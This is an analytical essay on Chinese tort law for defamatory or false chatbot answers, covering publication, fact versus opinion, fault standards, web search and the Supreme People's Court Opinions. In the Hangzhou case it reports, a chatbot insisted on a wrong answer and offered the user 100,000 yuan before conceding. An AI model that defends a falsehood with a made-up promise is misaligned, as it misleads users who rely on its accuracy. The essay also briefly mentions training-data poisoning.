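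The phrase "by reference" does not rule out Cheng's view. Chinese law uses it for rules that do not apply directly, so the court has not said that a chatbot's answer is a third party's content. The newspaper also does not report that a provider can be liable only after a complaint. A judge could treat inaction after a complaint as one kind of fault and still ask whether the provider was careless beforehand. However, Zhou's explanation supports the opposite reading, and a judge who follows it will probably not hold the provider liable for the first false answer about the actor. Cheng would at least examine how the company had prepared its data and model.

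Even after a complaint, a provider may have trouble complying. A forum can delete a post, but a chatbot can repeat the same falsehood in new words to another user. For similar reasons, *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* argues that the traditional notice-and-deletion procedure no longer works, and proposes a "new type" of network service provider with duties both to respond and to prevent.

### The promise of 100,000 yuan

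The ruling Cheng commented on in January 2026 raises a different difficulty. On 29 June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang was asking on behalf of a sibling. The chatbot gave wrong information about one of the campuses. When Liang objected, it insisted that it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's official admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

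In December 2025 the court held that the promise was not binding. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the newspaper report that carries Cheng's comment, gives four reasons. An AI is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or convey its own intentions. Neither common understanding nor business practice gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. Nothing showed that the company had agreed to be bound by the model's output.

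The chatbot's promise and its false information raise separate legal questions, so Cheng can treat the chatbot's answer as the company's act in tort and still agree that the promise did not bind the company. A promise binds as a *declaration of intent*, a statement by which someone means, or reasonably appears to mean, to create a legal obligation. Liability in tort needs no such intention. Suppose a shop assistant carelessly tells a customer that a ladder is safe, and jokes that the shop will pay a million yuan if it breaks. If the ladder breaks and the customer breaks a leg, nobody owes the million, but the shop may well have to pay for the injury.

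The court drew the same distinction. After rejecting the promise as a basis for liability, it applied ordinary fault liability to decide whether the company was liable in tort for the wrong information. It found that the company had taken reasonable care, and that Liang had not shown a loss or that the error had affected the application. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

Cheng's comment praises the judgment but treats the promise too simply, as in essence a question of whether an AI is an independent legal person. Software that is not a legal person can still commit a company, as when an online shop accepts an order automatically. The court's points about the company's intention and Liang's reliance explain the result better, and they help to explain why foreign courts have been stricter with businesses that use chatbots to speak to their own customers. A Canadian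 tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot had said about a discount, calling the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*). In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected a medical practice's defence that its chatbot was a third party, as DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports. A passenger has good reason to treat statements about fares on an airline's website as the airline's own, whereas Liang was using a general-purpose chatbot whose developer had no evident wish to be bound by a promise about the location of a campus.

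The judgment is harder to reconcile with Cheng's argument from control. The court refused to apply strict product liability partly because providers cannot sufficiently foresee and control what their systems generate. Cheng approved of the ruling in January, but in March attributed output to the provider because of its "substantive" control over the output's truth and accuracy. Both can be right if Cheng means control over how often a system goes wrong and the court meant control over a particular answer. On that reading, a company can have enough control for an answer to count as its own act and still have been unable to prevent it, so the actor's claim for damages will depend almost entirely on what counts as fault.

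## When an AI provider must pay for a defamatory answer

Before considering fault, a court would require the actor in Cheng's example to show that the false answer about tax evasion reached someone else and was the kind of statement that can damage a reputation.

### Publication

Reputation is what other people think of a person, so a false statement that only its target reads does not harm it. In defamation law, *publication* means communicating a statement to anyone other than the person it is about, and Cheng considers one such reader enough. If a stranger asks a chatbot whether the actor was punished for tax evasion and is wrongly told yes, the provider has published a false statement. In practice, the actor will sue only after hearing about the answer, perhaps from a friend who received it. Anyone who posts the answer online publishes it again, and is liable if they knew or should have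 known it was false, or did not take reasonable care to check it.

If the actor types in the same question, Cheng sees no publication in principle. Volokh and others disagree. They argue that the lie was available to the public because anyone could have asked. Cheng replies that prompts differ and developers keep updating their models, so the next user may get a different answer. Cheng makes an exception where other people have seen the lie or probably could have, for example because the plaintiff is a closely watched public figure. A famous actor is such a plaintiff, so the exception could easily apply to Cheng's own example. The rule matters more for people whom few others look up, such as an ordinary schoolteacher.

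Xu takes the opposite view for privacy, and treats a secret as public once a chatbot reveals it to one user, because any other user could have obtained it. It is hard to see why an answer about an illness should count as available to everyone if an answer about a tax penalty does not. A court could often avoid this question by looking at the provider's records. Xu mentions that OpenAI kept users' records for 30 days to monitor abuse, which would help to show how many people had received an answer.

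Cheng reports a Beijing Internet Court case that also involved private messages. A member of a photography chat group used AI software to turn another member's profile photo into a cartoon with bare breasts, and posted it to the group. The victim objected several times, but the user made more such pictures and sent them to the victim alone. The court held that making the first picture and posting it to the group violated the victim's right to reputation. Under Cheng's test, the later pictures would not violate that right because nobody else saw them, though they might well violate other personality rights.

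### Facts, opinions and fiction

If the chatbot's answer was a statement of fact and was basically true, the provider has a defence, however much the answer hurt the actor. If it was an opinion, which is neither true nor false, the provider can rely on fair comment unless the wording is insulting. Cheng thinks the court should read the answer as an average, unbiased reader would. Chatbots' answers tend to look factual, but Cheng points out that they also reflect the judgements of the people who label data and rank rival answers during training. Many answers mix fact and opinion, as when a chatbot calls the actor dishonest and gives the imaginary tax penalty as the reason. The actor can then challenge the false statement on which the opinion is based.

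A false statement may also be harmless. If a chatbot calls a full professor an associate professor or gets the year of a prize wrong, the person can demand a correction under the PIPL but has no claim for defamation.

The user's request also matters. Cheng borrows an example from Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley in which four different prompts lead a chatbot to describe a robbery by "Brian Lee".

| The user asks for | Cheng's reading of the answer |
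|---|---|
| Whatever the chatbot can say about Lee | False statement of fact |
| The crimes Lee has committed | False statement of fact |
| Facts to support the claim that Lee committed a robbery on a certain night in 2023 | Unclear |
| A story about a robber called Brian Lee | Fiction, so no defamation by the provider |

A user who asks for a made-up story and passes it off as true may be liable, but the AI company should not be. Cheng leaves open the case where a user asks for supporting facts, because the model may have been making up a story at the user's request or inventing evidence for something the user already believed. Cheng's average reader would probably take the answer as fact, since the user asked for facts and nothing marked the answer as fiction. The leading question seems more relevant to fault, where a court can ask whether the provider had prepared its system for such questions.

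### Walters v. OpenAI

Cheng uses the American case *Walters v. OpenAI* to illustrate the publication problem. ChatGPT had falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Cheng repeats a mistaken supposition that only Walters saw this. The user was a journalist, Frederick Riehl, who had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, so the case resembles the stranger's question about the actor. Cheng also attributes the ruling to a federal court, but the case had gone back to a state court in Georgia, which ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

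The mistake does not undermine Cheng's rule on publication, but the case exposes a gap in it. Cheng says one reader is enough because that reader now thinks less of the victim. This assumes that the reader believed the answer, and Riehl did not. The Georgia court held that the output could not reasonably be understood as stating facts in the circumstances, which included ChatGPT's warnings about errors. It also found that OpenAI was not at fault.

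Xu accepts that warnings and general knowledge of how chatbots work make users less likely to trust an answer, and that an answer nobody should believe does little harm to a reputation. But Xu expects people to trust chatbots more over time, and would therefore treat a false answer as initial evidence of harm and require the provider to prove that there was none. This is better than letting a standard warning decide the question, because any provider can add one.

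### Intent

The actor doesn't have to prove fault or even harm to demand that the provider stop producing the false statement, because the Civil Code allows such claims for all personality rights. But to get damages, the actor must prove intent or negligence.

Cheng finds intent in three situations: the company built the system mainly to generate insults and lies; it knew or should have known that its data or model would produce defamatory statements, and did nothing; or it knew or should have known that a user was generating such material, and let the user continue. In the third case, the company has helped the user and is jointly liable.

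Cheng defines negligence as failing to notice what one should and could have noticed. By that definition, a provider that should have known about a problem but didn't is negligent, not intentionally at fault. The distinction matters because the degree of fault affects how much a defendant pays. A loose reading of intent could also make every false answer intentional, because every provider knows that its model sometimes produces false statements.

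Xu is more convincing on this. A provider can foresee that some false answers will occur but not which ones, so it is at most negligent when the answer appears. Even breaking a regulation does not prove that it foresaw and accepted the harm. It may be acting intentionally if it does nothing after receiving a valid complaint.

Cheng's wording closely follows the knowledge rule, which also treats "knew" and "should have known" alike. Cheng argued that this rule does not protect chatbot providers, but in effect brings it back as a ground for holding them liable. This ground would rarely apply to a case like the one in Beijing, because the software's provider could hardly have known what a single user was doing with a photo. The court in that case called the software a tool and held the user responsible for choosing to make and post the picture.

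### Negligence

Cheng uses a two-part test for negligence, citing Wang Liming. The court first looks at the provider's statutory duties. If a duty is meant to keep output truthful or lawful, breaking it counts as negligence. The Interim Measures require providers to check samples of their data labels, so a provider that never did would be negligent without further argument. The actor would presumably still have to connect the unchecked labels to the false claim about taxes, which could be very difficult. These duties require the provider to take certain steps, and a provider that took them has not broken the law merely because an answer was false.

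If the provider met its duties, or none applied, the court asks whether a service of that type could have prevented the false answer with the technology of the time. Cheng would have judges use the factors in Article 998, such as the parties' occupations, how far the statement spread, its consequences and the degree of fault. These are a poor guide to whether the provider was careless. The degree of fault cannot help a judge decide whether there was any fault, and how far the statement spread is weak evidence of how carefully the company trained its model. The factors are more useful for deciding how much the provider should pay.

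Cheng quotes with approval a more practical copyright ruling from Hangzhou. The court considered the type of service, the state of the technology, the cost and feasibility of a safer design, the effect of possible precautions, and how liability would affect the industry. It compared the provider with a reasonable company in the same business. Cheng credits the Hangzhou Internet Court, but the docket number belongs to the city's Intermediate People's Court, which hears appeals from it.

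The quoted passage is also hard to reconcile with Cheng's position that the victim has to prove negligence. Under that passage, the provider is at fault unless it *can prove* that it took the precautions the technology allowed, which is close to presumed fault.

Cheng concedes that providers cannot fully control output. Cheng says that a false answer may come from bad labelling, from the model making things up, or from outsiders who "poison" the training data. The provider fully controls only the labelling. If judges ask whether the company could have stopped this particular answer, rather than how it built and tested its system, they will nearly always find that it could not, and calling the answer the provider's act will help the actor very little.

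### Why web search changes the duty

Without web search, a chatbot's answer comes only from the model's parameters, so invented facts are more likely. Cheng says the court should consider how hard they were to eliminate at the time.

When search is turned on, the system finds public pages and writes an answer from them. Cheng treats the provider in this case partly like a newspaper that reprints someone else's story, with a duty under Article 1026 to check it reasonably. That article tells courts to consider factors including how credible the source was and how easily the defendant could have checked the content. In Cheng's view, the provider has done enough if the answer gives a real, working link that supports the statement, because it cannot investigate whether every page on the internet is true.

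Cheng does, however, treat an invented link or a quotation that appears nowhere online as proof of negligence. This is presumably because software can easily check whether a page exists and contains the quoted words, without anyone having to investigate the actor's taxes.

Cheng's rule is too generous to providers in some cases. It treats an anonymous forum post like a notice from the tax authority as long as both links work, although Article 1026 lists the credibility of the source first. Cheng also says that if the actor merely disputes what the linked page says, the court should not treat the chatbot's statement as false. But a source does not make a false statement true. It is a good reason to find that the provider was not at fault and so owes no damages. If the court instead holds that the statement was not false, the actor also loses the claim to have it stopped, which does not depend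 on fault.

The distinction also assumes that users decide whether to search, but many chatbots now search automatically when a question seems to need it. If a chatbot could have searched but answered a question about someone's criminal record from memory, its provider has made a choice that a court should examine.

### Other standards of liability

Chinese scholars disagree about whether the victim should have to prove fault. Xu's survey of the debate lists Wang Liming as supporting fault liability and an earlier article by Xu as supporting strict liability. One expert draft of an AI law would presume fault. Another would presume it only for "critical" AI and apply ordinary fault liability to the rest. This second draft is a milder version of the European Parliament's 2020 proposal of strict liability for high-risk systems.

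| Standard | Supporters | If nobody can show how careful the provider was |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Cheng, Wang | The actor gets nothing |
| Presumed fault | Zhu, for processors of personal information | The provider pays |
| Strict liability | Xu, in the earlier article | The provider pays, and would pay even if it proved that it was careful |

Strict liability would compensate the actor most reliably and give providers a reason to look for new precautions. It would also make them pay for errors no one knows how to prevent. There is little support for applying product liability, a form of strict liability, to chatbots. Xu would normally apply it where generative AI is part of a physical device, such as a humanoid robot.

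Zhu's presumption is the more serious challenge to Cheng's view because it could apply to Cheng's own example. A false report of a tax penalty is also false personal information about the actor. If the provider counts as a processor, the actor might sue over the same sentence under the PIPL, and the provider would have to prove that it was careful. Cheng mentions the PIPL as a source of providers' statutory duties and of the right to have harmless errors corrected, but does not explain why the victim of a harmful error should sue for defamation instead, which is harder.

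Zhu also proposes a rule for cases where nobody can tell whose conduct caused the error. When something falls from an apartment block and nobody can find out who dropped it, the Civil Code makes the residents who might have done so compensate the victim, unless they can show that they did not. Zhu would extend this rule to the AI provider and the user, which seems unfair to a user who asked an honest question about an actor.

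### The Supreme People's Court's rules

Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that before the court issued its Opinions in September 2026, Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes on AI harms. The court's newspaper contrasts the case about the 100,000-yuan promise, which the provider won, with one in which a court held a provider liable after its AI made up criminal charges. The second case is much closer to the actor's situation.

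The Opinions give judges a better list of factors for deciding fault. These include the setting, how autonomous and transparent the system is, the risks, the precautions the developer and provider took, and what was technically possible. Unlike Article 998's factors, most of these concern what a careful company would have done.

Under the Opinions, judges should be cautious about holding providers liable, and a complaint must include initial evidence of the violation and the complainant's real identity. The wording of the rule on complaints gives some support to Cheng's view that the answer is the provider's own. It cites Article 1195, the notice rule, only where a user has deliberately provoked the content. Where the model produced the falsehood by itself, a provider that ignores a complaint is liable, and the Opinions mention no other wrongdoer.

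The official explanation is that providers cannot foresee every prompt, which weighs against Cheng's inference that they have control. Zhou Jiahai said that output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt (CCTV News, 2026, *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？最高法发文明确*). The first two overlap with the data, algorithms and models on which Cheng bases his inference, but Zhou gives more weight to the prompt.

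A provider still risks liability if it simply waits for complaints. According to the court's newspaper, the court's adjudication committee, its highest internal body, would not rule out liability under the knowledge rule for a provider that ignores an obvious violation. The committee thought companies that take the profits must also take responsibility. But the knowledge rule covers wrongs by users, and the stranger who asked about the actor did nothing wrong. To make the provider pay for the first false answer, a judge would have to stretch that rule or, as Cheng proposes, apply ordinary fault liability.

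The Opinions also help victims with proof. If a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's claim that they are unfavourable to that party, as the Beijing News commentary explains. An actor could rely on this rule when seeking training records and chat logs. Copyright owners get more help. China Youth Daily (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports that a developer who denies copying must produce evidence about its training data, training process and how the model works. The court's reason is that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence. The same is true in defamation cases, but the newspaper reports the rule only for copyright.

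Judges can issue injunctions under the Civil Code against AI providers as well as users. China Youth Daily gives the example of someone whose face appears in a fake sexual story and who can show that waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. The Opinions' position on using lawfully public personal information as training data is close to Cheng's reading of the Civil Code.

### How much the actor would get

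Cheng's article leaves damages aside, and Xu's analysis of them is discouraging for victims. The actor can recover the cost of gathering evidence, but would struggle to prove lost work, and no one can say how much of a provider's profit came from one false sentence. The judge therefore has to choose a figure. Xu thinks it should normally be low and exclude compensation for distress, unless the provider ignored a complaint. If the stranger reposts the false statement and the actor loses a film role as a result, Xu would hold the stranger responsible for that loss. The provider might have to pay in advance for future repetitions, but only if they are likely.

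Copyright awards give some idea of the scale of damages. The Guangzhou Internet Court awarded 10,000 yuan, including expenses, in a dispute over AI pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. Xu suggests fixed statutory damages for personality rights, so that victims who cannot prove a loss still receive something. When legislators drafted the PIPL, they rejected statutory damages of 500 to 1,000 yuan per person because one data leak can affect huge numbers of people. Xu does not expect that many claims over chatbot defamation, because a false statement usually has only one victim, even if the chatbot repeats it.

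A correction may help the actor more than damages. Xu proposes that the provider use its chat records to find the users who received the false answer and send them a correction, or publish one on its website if it cannot identify them. Xu admits that low damages will not make providers prevent further false answers, and would rely on penalties from regulators for that.
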